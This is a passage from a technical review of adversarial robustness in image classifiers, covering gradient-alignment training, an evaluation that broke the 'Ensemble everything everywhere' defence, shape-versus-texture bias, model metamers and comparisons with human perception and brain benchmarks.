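| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even when a network was trained with perturbations limited to 1/255, its gradients followed the object, and large perturbations turned images of cats into dogs and trucks into cars. This network was as accurate as the standard one on unaltered images, but had almost no robustness at the usual limit of 8/255.

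Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that readable gradients don't require high robustness. But their result doesn't show that gradients can be readable without any robustness, because the network still classified a third of the images correctly under an attack four times larger than any it had trained on. A more cautious reading is that a little robustness makes gradients much more readable, and that the usual benchmark limit is too strict to detect that little robustness.

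Weak adversarial training also improved accuracy on images of a different kind from those used in training. A standard network trained on photographed house numbers classified 53.98% of MNIST digits correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 75.99% with a perturbation limit of 1/255, but only to 69.25% with a limit of 8/255. Training with weak random noise gave 74.65%, so the improvement doesn't depend on adversarial examples either.

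### Training gradients to point towards a class

To test whether readable gradients cause robustness, researchers need a way to produce them without first making the network robust. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019), Chan, Tay and Ong transferred robustness from one network to another through input gradients. But their method needs a robust teacher network, which could pass on more than readability.

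Ganz and colleagues avoided this problem by taking reference directions from other sources. For each image $x$ and class $k$, a direction $g(x,k)$ shows how the image should change to look more like that class. They trained the network on unaltered images to minimise

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_k\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x z_k(x),\,g(x,k)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the logit's gradient points in the reference direction and 0 when the two are perpendicular. It doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the extra term doesn't directly reward small gradients.

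Three of the reference directions are found by subtracting the current image from a target, which is either one fixed image of the class, the average of all the training images in the class, or the image most similar to the current one in a sample from the class. The fourth comes from a diffusion model, which estimates the score with and without a class label. By Bayes' rule, as in classifier guidance, the difference between these scores is the gradient an ideal classifier would have.

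Diffusion models work with noisy images, so Ganz and colleagues had to choose a noise level. With too little noise, the two scores are almost identical, and with too much, their difference depends little on the particular image. A medium level gave directions that changed the object itself, for example by adding a horse's features.

They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 |
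|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four sources made the network much more robust, and a larger λ gave clearer class features and higher robust accuracy. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images, the diffusion scores gave 65.96% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, compared with 46.33% for adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, robust accuracy was only 25.21% under ℓ2 attacks and 5.50% under ℓ∞ attacks.

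AutoAttack is a fairly reliable test here because the finished networks are ordinary classifiers with no random steps to hide their gradients. But Ganz and colleagues ran the attacks themselves, and an attack designed for these networks might find more weaknesses.

Even if the figures are right, readability may not be what made the networks robust, because the references also contain information about the classes. Suppose that every logit's gradient exactly matched the vector from the image to the class average $r_k$. The logit would then be

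$$z_k(x)=-\tfrac12\|x-r_k\|^2+\text{constant}$$

and, if the constants were equal, the network would choose the class with the nearest average. An average of thousands of photographs is a blur, so this classifier would use broad patterns of colour and brightness and ignore fine texture. The training needs to push a network only part of the way towards such a classifier to discourage fragile patterns. References that conveyed the same information but looked meaningless to people might work just as well.

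### Aligning gradients with edges

An edge map contains no direct information about the class, so it allows a cleaner test of whether readable gradients bring robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer to make its logit gradients match the edges in each photograph, again without penalizing the size of the gradients. On ImageNet, this network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255. Robust accuracy was zero for the standard network and 56.12% for the adversarially trained one.

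They take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result is surprising because a network could satisfy the new loss without becoming more robust, by adding the same edge-producing function to every logit. Training evidently produced a different solution, but the robustness depends on how training changes the network, not on edge-like gradients alone.

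This shortcut wouldn't work on the loss gradient, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues didn't get good results when they tried to align loss gradients with edges. Their successful version also shows that alignment is a poor measure of robustness. At each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative of the target class's logit over the three colour channels. The correlation of this map with edges was 0.61 for the edge-trained network and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one, although the adversarially trained network was far more robust.

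Bansal and Kancharla used a related method in *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, guiding a network's gradients with a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 57% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and 23% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, close to what Ganz and colleagues achieved with diffusion scores. The method also trains the network to be stable under noise, which can bring robustness even without guiding the gradients. Their ImageNet results are hard to interpret because the baseline ResNet-18 kept 43% accuracy under a ten-step attack at 4/255, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 0.25% for a standard ResNet-50 under a similar attack.

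### A readable network that was easy to fool

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed that a network will be robust if adversarial attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. Its defence seemed to confirm this without adversarial training. The defence copies each CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise and small shifts, and feeds all the copies to the network together. Several layers then make their own predictions. A rule called CrossMax adjusts these predictions so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes each class's third-highest score across the layers.

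Following this network's gradients from a plain grey square produced recognisable apples and other objects. Large attacks turned a pear into two apples and an elephant into a green, spiky dinosaur. A combination of three such networks reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks.

But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that much of this robustness was an illusion. They trained a single network with the published code and measured its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images as they strengthened the attack:

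| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, but replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search | 32.6% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random noise and shifts | 27.5% |
| Also using more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 47.9% under AutoAttack and 13.6% under the strongest attacks. An earlier version of the evaluation gave lower figures, but a programming error had allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort found the error, and the figures here come from the corrected version.

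The same gradients can produce a convincing apple but fail to find a nearby adversarial example because of the shape of the loss. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found many sharp spikes, mostly caused by the random noise and shifts. Averaging over that randomness revealed a smoother slope underneath. A long search can make progress by following the broad slope, even if many of its steps go the wrong way, but a search confined to a small region can get stuck among the spikes.

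The defence therefore shows that recognisable class features don't guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness. The experiments with aligned gradients are still evidence that training for readability tends to improve robustness, but a readable gradient can't replace a strong attack when testing a particular network.

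### Recognisable images from standard networks

The contrast between standard and robust networks also depends on how the search changes an image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated recognisable pictures from seven ImageNet classifiers at once, none of them adversarially trained. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) developed the method further with CLIP models, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and caption match.

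They write the picture as a sum of components $P_r$ of different resolutions, from a single colour to a full image of 224 by 224 pixels:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}(P_r)\Big)$$

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components together so that CLIP's output for the picture matches its output for a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". It takes 100 steps, each using 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the picture.

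The full-resolution component could produce any picture on its own, so adding the others doesn't make new pictures possible. It changes which ones the search reaches first. For a row of four pixels, suppose that the target score rises fastest along (3, −1, 2, 0). When each value of a coarse component covers several pixels, its derivative is the sum of theirs:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
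|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-value component | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two-value component | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-value component | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Combined change | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The average change is seven times as large as before, but the difference between the first two pixels is still 4. Patterns that cover large areas therefore grow much faster than fine noise. In a full-sized picture, the single-colour component alone would make a uniform change in brightness grow about 50,000 times as fast, if we ignore the effect of tanh.

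When Fort and Whitaker changed the pixels directly, they got noise. Using several CLIP models and altered copies produced some structure, but the picture became coherent only when they added the different resolutions. They conclude that standard networks contain rich knowledge of how to generate images that ordinary searches don't find.

Part of that conclusion is hard to dispute. Nothing in the sum of components describes a volcano, so the shape of the mountain and the plume must come from CLIP. The method also brings in far less outside knowledge than a decoder or generator trained on photographs. But the procedure supplies much of the natural look. Fort and Whitaker note that their pictures, like photographs, vary mostly at large scales, and favouring coarse components would encourage this whatever the network had learned. They also had to steer the search away from the phrase "Optical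 Character Recognition" to keep the caption from appearing as text in the picture.

The noisy copies also matter. Averaging their gradients gives the gradient of a smoothed classifier, as in randomized smoothing, so the search follows a classifier that is more robust than the original network. Fort and Whitaker report no measurements of how much each part contributes, and they found that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

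Standard networks thus respond to the visible features of a class, but also to many noise-like patterns, which a direct search in pixel space finds first. Adversarial training weakens the response to those patterns, so the same search can find the visible features unaided. This fits the earlier finding that a trained decoder can reconstruct photographs from a standard network's logits.

### Other kinds of network

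Networks of different designs can have readable gradients. Ganz and colleagues tested their method on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, the version using diffusion scores reached 61.02% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, compared with 42.99% for ℓ2 adversarial training. It also produced clearer class features. Adversarially trained face-recognition networks and networks trained without class labels have readable gradients too.

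CLIP, a network trained on captions, can also be used to generate recognisable images. Fort and Whitaker recovered the main objects, colours and layout of a picture from CLIP's 512-number summary of it. But these were standard CLIP models, so the results don't show what adversarial training would change.

The closest evidence on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, comes from a simpler task. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks to name bird species, then used a heat map of each network's activations to draw a box around the bird. The box overlapped enough with a hand-drawn one in 60.37% of images for the standard network and 77.93% for the network with the weakest adversarial training. Stronger adversarial training reduced this to 69.93%. Weak adversarial training can therefore help a classifier locate an object, but a network that already learns from labelled pixels might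 benefit less.

Language models need a different definition because their input is a sequence of separate words or word fragments, with no equivalent of slightly brightening a pixel. A researcher can calculate a gradient over the numbers that represent each word, but a small step along it usually leads to a point that matches no word. The tests used for image classifiers therefore don't carry over directly.

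## How closely robust networks match human perception

Researchers often describe robust networks as "aligned with human perception", but the phrase can mean at least four things. A network's gradients might highlight the parts of a picture a person would point to. Its decisions might depend on the same cues as a person's, such as an object's outline. The network and the person might share invariances, meaning that the same changes to a picture leave their answers unchanged. Or the two might make the same errors.

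A network can match human perception in one way without matching it in others. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" whenever it contains two pointed ears. People use ears as a cue too, and the network's gradient would probably outline them. But the network would also apply the label to a fox, and to a pair of ears surrounded by static, which few people would call a cat.

Nobody can measure a person's input gradient, so the evidence for similar gradients is mostly that the networks' maps look right to a viewer. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether the maps still look right when the photograph changes. They pushed every pixel value towards black or white in some photographs and altered others with style transfer, which gives a photograph the textures of a painting but keeps its outlines. SmoothGrad maps from adversarially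 trained networks followed the object's contours in every version. Maps from standard networks stayed noisy even when the picture was almost pure black and white. Networks trained against attacks that warp the image produced quite different maps and had little resistance to PGD.

### Shape or texture

Style transfer can also show whether a network relies on shape or texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced a test for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes ResNets. The test uses pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People tend to answer "cat", while standard ImageNet networks tend to answer "elephant".

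In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) gave this test to standard networks of three designs and to versions adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3. They used 1,200 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, drawn from 16 broad categories, and counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

They also altered ordinary ImageNet photographs to remove one of the cues. Cutting a photograph into square patches and shuffling them destroys the object's shape. Repainting it in a random style, reducing it to black and white or keeping only a silhouette removes some or all of the texture. The first row below gives the share of counted answers that matched the shape. The other rows give accuracy on altered photographs whose originals both versions of the network had classified correctly:

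| | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict test: shape answers | 26.4% | 65.3% | 25.1% | 65.6% | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Shuffled patches | 34.6% | 16.9% | 49.7% | 31.2% | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Repainted | 6.3% | 9.1% | 13.7% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Black and white | 20.1% | 35.3% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 17.0% | 53.9% |
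| Silhouette | 7.7% | 9.3% | 10.2% | 24.1% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Common corruptions | 35.1% | 44.9% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 56.9% | 48.8% |

On average, 67% of the robust networks' counted answers matched the shape, compared with 25% for the standard networks. The robust networks also recognised more shapes, so their higher share can't be explained only by worse texture recognition. Each network gave between 669 and 877 counted answers, so every robust network must have recognised at least 437 shapes, and no standard network more than 231.

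The altered photographs mostly support the same conclusion. Shuffling reduced the robust networks' accuracy more than the standard networks', while removing texture usually reduced it less. The robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on repainted photographs, although Chen and colleagues call the robust networks' advantage on images without texture consistent. Even the best robust network recognised less than a quarter of the silhouettes. Two of the three robust networks also did worse than their standard versions on common corruptions such as noise and blur, so relying on shape didn't make them better at recognising poor pictures in general.

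Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, and less accurate networks might respond differently to repainted ones for that reason alone. To check this, Zhang and Zhu included a standard network that they had deliberately undertrained. They used ResNet-18 networks on Tiny ImageNet and on Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs. Accuracy on repainted pictures again covers only those whose originals the network classified correctly:

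| Training | Caltech-256, original | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, original | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |

The undertrained network did no better on repainted pictures than the fully trained one, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Training with a limit of 1/255 had about as much effect as training with 8/255, although it gave almost no robustness at 8/255, the usual benchmark limit. Under a PGD attack of that size, the weakly trained network classified only 1.7% of Caltech-256 images and 0.2% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly found that readable gradients appeared after very weak adversarial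 training.

"Shape" may be too strong a word for what these networks use. Zhang and Zhu also found that adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones on blurred photographs and worse on photographs that kept only the fine detail. A network that responds mainly to coarse patterns will classify by outline more readily than by texture, even if nothing in it represents the form of a whole object.

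Measurements inside the networks support this. Chen and colleagues compared where each unit was active with areas people had labelled with about 1,400 concepts. The robust GoogLeNet had twice as many colour detectors as the standard one and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer object-part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 40 more units for sky and 30 fewer for dogs.

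The robust AlexNet relies more on shape than the standard one, even though it has more texture detectors. Chen and colleagues switched off each unit in turn and counted how many shape and texture answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, the texture units mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, they mattered about equally for both. These "texture" units seem to detect simple patterns that can help identify either texture or shape.

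A preference for shape doesn't require robustness either. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training on pictures with altered colours, added noise and blur substantially reduces texture bias. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted photographs classified images by shape in 81% of cases, more than any of the robust networks Chen and colleagues tested.

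How strongly standard networks depend on texture is also uncertain. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original finding and proposes suppressing individual kinds of features instead of setting them against each other. This objection affects what the conflict test shows about standard networks more than the comparison with robust ones, because the two also differed when Chen and colleagues removed one cue at a time.

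### Images with matching activations

A network can use the right cue and still be insensitive to things that people notice. Metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks. They started from white noise and changed it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph, much as in representation inversion. Because each later layer depends only on the one before, the later activations also match, and the network classifies both images the same way.

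If people shared the network's invariances, they would also see the same kind of object in the photograph and the synthesised image. Feather and colleagues tested this with about 20 people per experiment. Each person saw an image, followed by a burst of noise to cut short further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. The researchers kept a synthesised image only if the network gave it the same class as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two random photographs matched each other.

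They tested ten standard networks, including five trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. Images matched at early layers looked like the original photographs, and people could name them. People recognised fewer of the images matched at later layers, and for the last layers their answers were close to guessing. Many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without class labels gave similar results, so training on labels doesn't explain the problem. Texture bias doesn't explain it either, because images from networks trained on repainted photographs were just as hard to recognise.

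Feather and colleagues compared standard networks with five adversarially trained ones that differed in design and perturbation limit. In every case, people recognised significantly more of the adversarially trained network's images. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. Penalising rough-looking images during the search made a standard AlexNet's images easier to recognise, but still not as easy as those from an adversarially trained AlexNet, so the improvement involves more than smoothness.

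Even so, images matched at the late layers of robust networks remained harder to recognise than photographs, and many were unrecognisable. Having only 16 options also makes the networks seem closer to human perception than they are, since a person can often pick the right one from a badly distorted picture. In a similar test of speech-recognition networks, people had to identify a word from 793 possibilities. Adversarial training generally made the matched sounds easier to understand, but many were still unintelligible.

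Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore. It doesn't directly prevent the network from ignoring changes that people notice, as happened with the MNIST networks that became too invariant. This may be why more robustness doesn't reliably make the matched images easier to recognise. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but most of that correlation came from the gap between standard and adversarially trained networks. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

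Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that seemed equally robust, though neither was adversarially trained. One blurred its internal maps before shrinking them, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The other, VOneAlexNet, began with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. People recognised far more of the first network's images. However, VOneAlexNet may be less robust than it seemed. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel could not test VOne-type networks properly with AutoAttack, and they suspect that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of these networks.

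Much of what standard networks disregard but people don't seems to be specific to each network. When Feather and colleagues showed one standard network's late-layer images to other networks, those networks, like people, usually failed to recognise them. Other networks recognised images from adversarially trained networks more often, and the images that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Adversarial training apparently removes some of a network's peculiarities, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that robust networks of different designs have more similar representations.

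Each person may have peculiar invariances as well. Nobody can check this in the same way, because the search for metamers needs the gradients of the system it studies. *MAME* proposes using people's responses to guide the search instead. Feather and colleagues think that peculiar invariances are avoidable, since changes to a network's training or design can greatly reduce them.

The test can rule out a network as a model of human vision, but passing it is only weak evidence that the network is a good model. A network that copied its input would pass perfectly, because only the original photograph would match its activations.

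### Changes that also mislead people

Researchers can also use robust networks to find changes to a picture that alter what people report seeing. Gaziv and colleagues changed about 90% of people's answers with perturbations whose ℓ2 length was at most 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

The effect held with other photographs and longer viewing times. People chose the intended category in 60% of cases in the main experiment, 51% when the starting photographs came from a different collection of the same animals, and 55% when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The network could also combine two categories, such as frog and bird, in one picture, so that people often chose one or the other.

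The networks were still more sensitive to perturbations than people were. A perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as it disrupted those of a similarly trained network. Perturbations between those two sizes fool the network, while most people still see the original object.

Raising the perturbation limit in adversarial training didn't always narrow this gap. Gaziv and colleagues compared networks trained at ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. Perturbations from the network trained at 3 changed people's answers most efficiently, and those from the network trained at 1 were much weaker.

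The human errors may not be errors, because Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the category of the original photograph. If the network's changes make a dog look convincingly like a bird, a person who answers "bird" has described the new picture correctly. The experiment is strong evidence that people and robust networks respond to the same visible features, but weaker evidence that they make the same mistakes. Strong evidence of shared mistakes would require pictures that still show the original object but mislead both.

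Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10 images attacked at the usual limit of 8/255. They roughly estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, whereas their best network misclassifies about 26%. On these figures, people would also reject the original label for somewhat more than a third of the images the network misclassifies, but would still accept it for the rest.

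### The region a network assigns to a class

Except for the matching of activations, these experiments mostly concern images near real photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) instead studies the whole perceptual manifold of a class such as "cat", which is the set of all images that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence.

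Salvatore and colleagues drew samples from this region by starting with random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passed 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction, the effective dimension, or participation ratio, is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

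If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with variances 9 and 1, $d$ is $100/82\approx1.2$, because the first direction has most of the variance.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For the most robust networks it was about 250, averaged over the classes, and for real photographs of a single class it was about 10. On ImageNet, the effective dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

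CLIP gave similar results. The images it matched to the caption "a photo of a bedroom" varied in over 135,000 effective dimensions and looked like noise. A caption of random letters gave about the same number of dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these huge regions explain adversarial examples. If a region extends in nearly every direction, any image is likely to be close to it. The expected squared distance from a random image to a randomly placed flat surface is $(D-d)/6$, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface and $D$ is the dimension of the space. With $D=3{,}072$, this is about 510 for a 10-dimensional surface but only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

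Two of their results agree with this account. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and the search from random noise had to travel further to reach those regions. None of these networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. But the correlation doesn't show that higher dimension causes fragility, since both could result from the network's sensitivity to noise-like patterns.

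The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio, which describes the spread of the samples. Every such region actually has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. In a standard network the search hardly moves from its starting point, and a million images of pure random noise would also have an effective dimension of about 3,060. The result therefore mainly shows that a slight change makes the network confidently classify almost any noise image as a cat, which is not how people see.

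In robust networks, the search has to change the noise much more, and the pictures show what it adds. They contained recognisable objects only for the classes with the lowest dimensions in the more robust networks:

| Robust accuracy of the network | Effective dimension of its classes | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016 | None |
| 60.0% | Dog 307, horse 289 | Dog and horse |
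| 71.1% | Horse 140, dog 133, deer 80 | Horse, dog and deer |

Samples for other classes in the last two networks still looked like noise. On ImageNet, samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the samples' directions of greatest variation overlapped with those of real photographs only slightly more than chance would predict.

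Different starting points may explain why these results seem to conflict with the convincing pictures that robust networks can generate. Santurkar and colleagues began with random images that had the typical colours and layout of a class, whereas this search begins with uniform noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. Gaziv and colleagues also tried starting from uniform noise, with an ImageNet network and a perturbation limit of 30. People chose the intended animal 70% of the time, but for some animals the pictures were often unconvincing. When people must choose one of nine answers, they may pick "dog" because of a faint resemblance, even if nobody would otherwise call the picture a dog.

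### Brain recordings and behavioural tests

If robustness made networks more like human vision in general, robust networks should also do better on tests that compare networks with brains and behaviour. Hoak and colleagues, in work published in January 2026, examined this across 144 networks and 105 benchmarks from a collection called Brain-Score. Some benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from visual areas of the brain. Others compare its answers with people's, or measure its accuracy on difficult images. The researchers averaged each network's scores within each group and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy the average explained:

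| Average score | ℓ∞ limit 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on difficult images | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The link was weak in every case and became weaker as the attack grew stronger. None of the three correlations was statistically significant at an attack limit of 1/255. Hoak and colleagues set the limits far below the usual ones so they could see differences among networks that a stronger attack would reduce to zero accuracy. The result therefore applies to a broad mixture of mostly fragile networks, and is less informative about how the most robust ones compare with people.

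Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest limit, these included tests of whether a network relies on shape when shape and texture conflict, which agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues. Another measured how well a network's activations predict the responses of V2, an early visual area, to natural textures. Hoak and colleagues conclude that training networks to do well on such benchmarks could make them more robust, but their correlations can't establish this. They also calculated 315 correlations, one for each of 105 benchmarks at each of three limits, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if the tests were independent.

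According to Gaziv and colleagues, earlier studies found that adversarially trained networks match recordings from the primate visual system more closely than standard ones do. In one of those studies, units in the deep layers of robust networks were about as sensitive to adversarial changes as neurons in the corresponding brain area.

Brain-recording scores can nevertheless miss large differences between networks. When Feather and colleagues ran their metamer experiments, three of the first five standard networks they tested ranked first, second and fourth on one such benchmark, yet people could hardly recognise any of their late-layer images. Across 26 vision networks, the scores did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the matched images. Most of the scores measure how well a weighted combination of a network's activations predicts recorded brain responses. Two networks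 can predict these responses equally well for the test pictures and still be insensitive to very different changes to those pictures.
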